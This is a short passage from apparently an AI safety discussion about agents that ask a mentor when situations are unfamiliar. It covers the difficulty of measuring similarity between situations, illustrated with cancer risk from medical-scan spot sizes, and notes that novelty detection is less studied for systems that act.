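Another obstacle is judging which situations are similar. Agents that ask a mentor need a reliable measure of distance from earlier situations, though they don't need to know L or the features that make local generalisation true. Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with medical scans. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry a similar risk of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, an agent that compares spots by size alone would treat the two as alike and apply an old answer when it should have asked. Plaut notes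 in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have studied the detection of unfamiliar inputs widely for tasks such as image classification, but less for systems that act.
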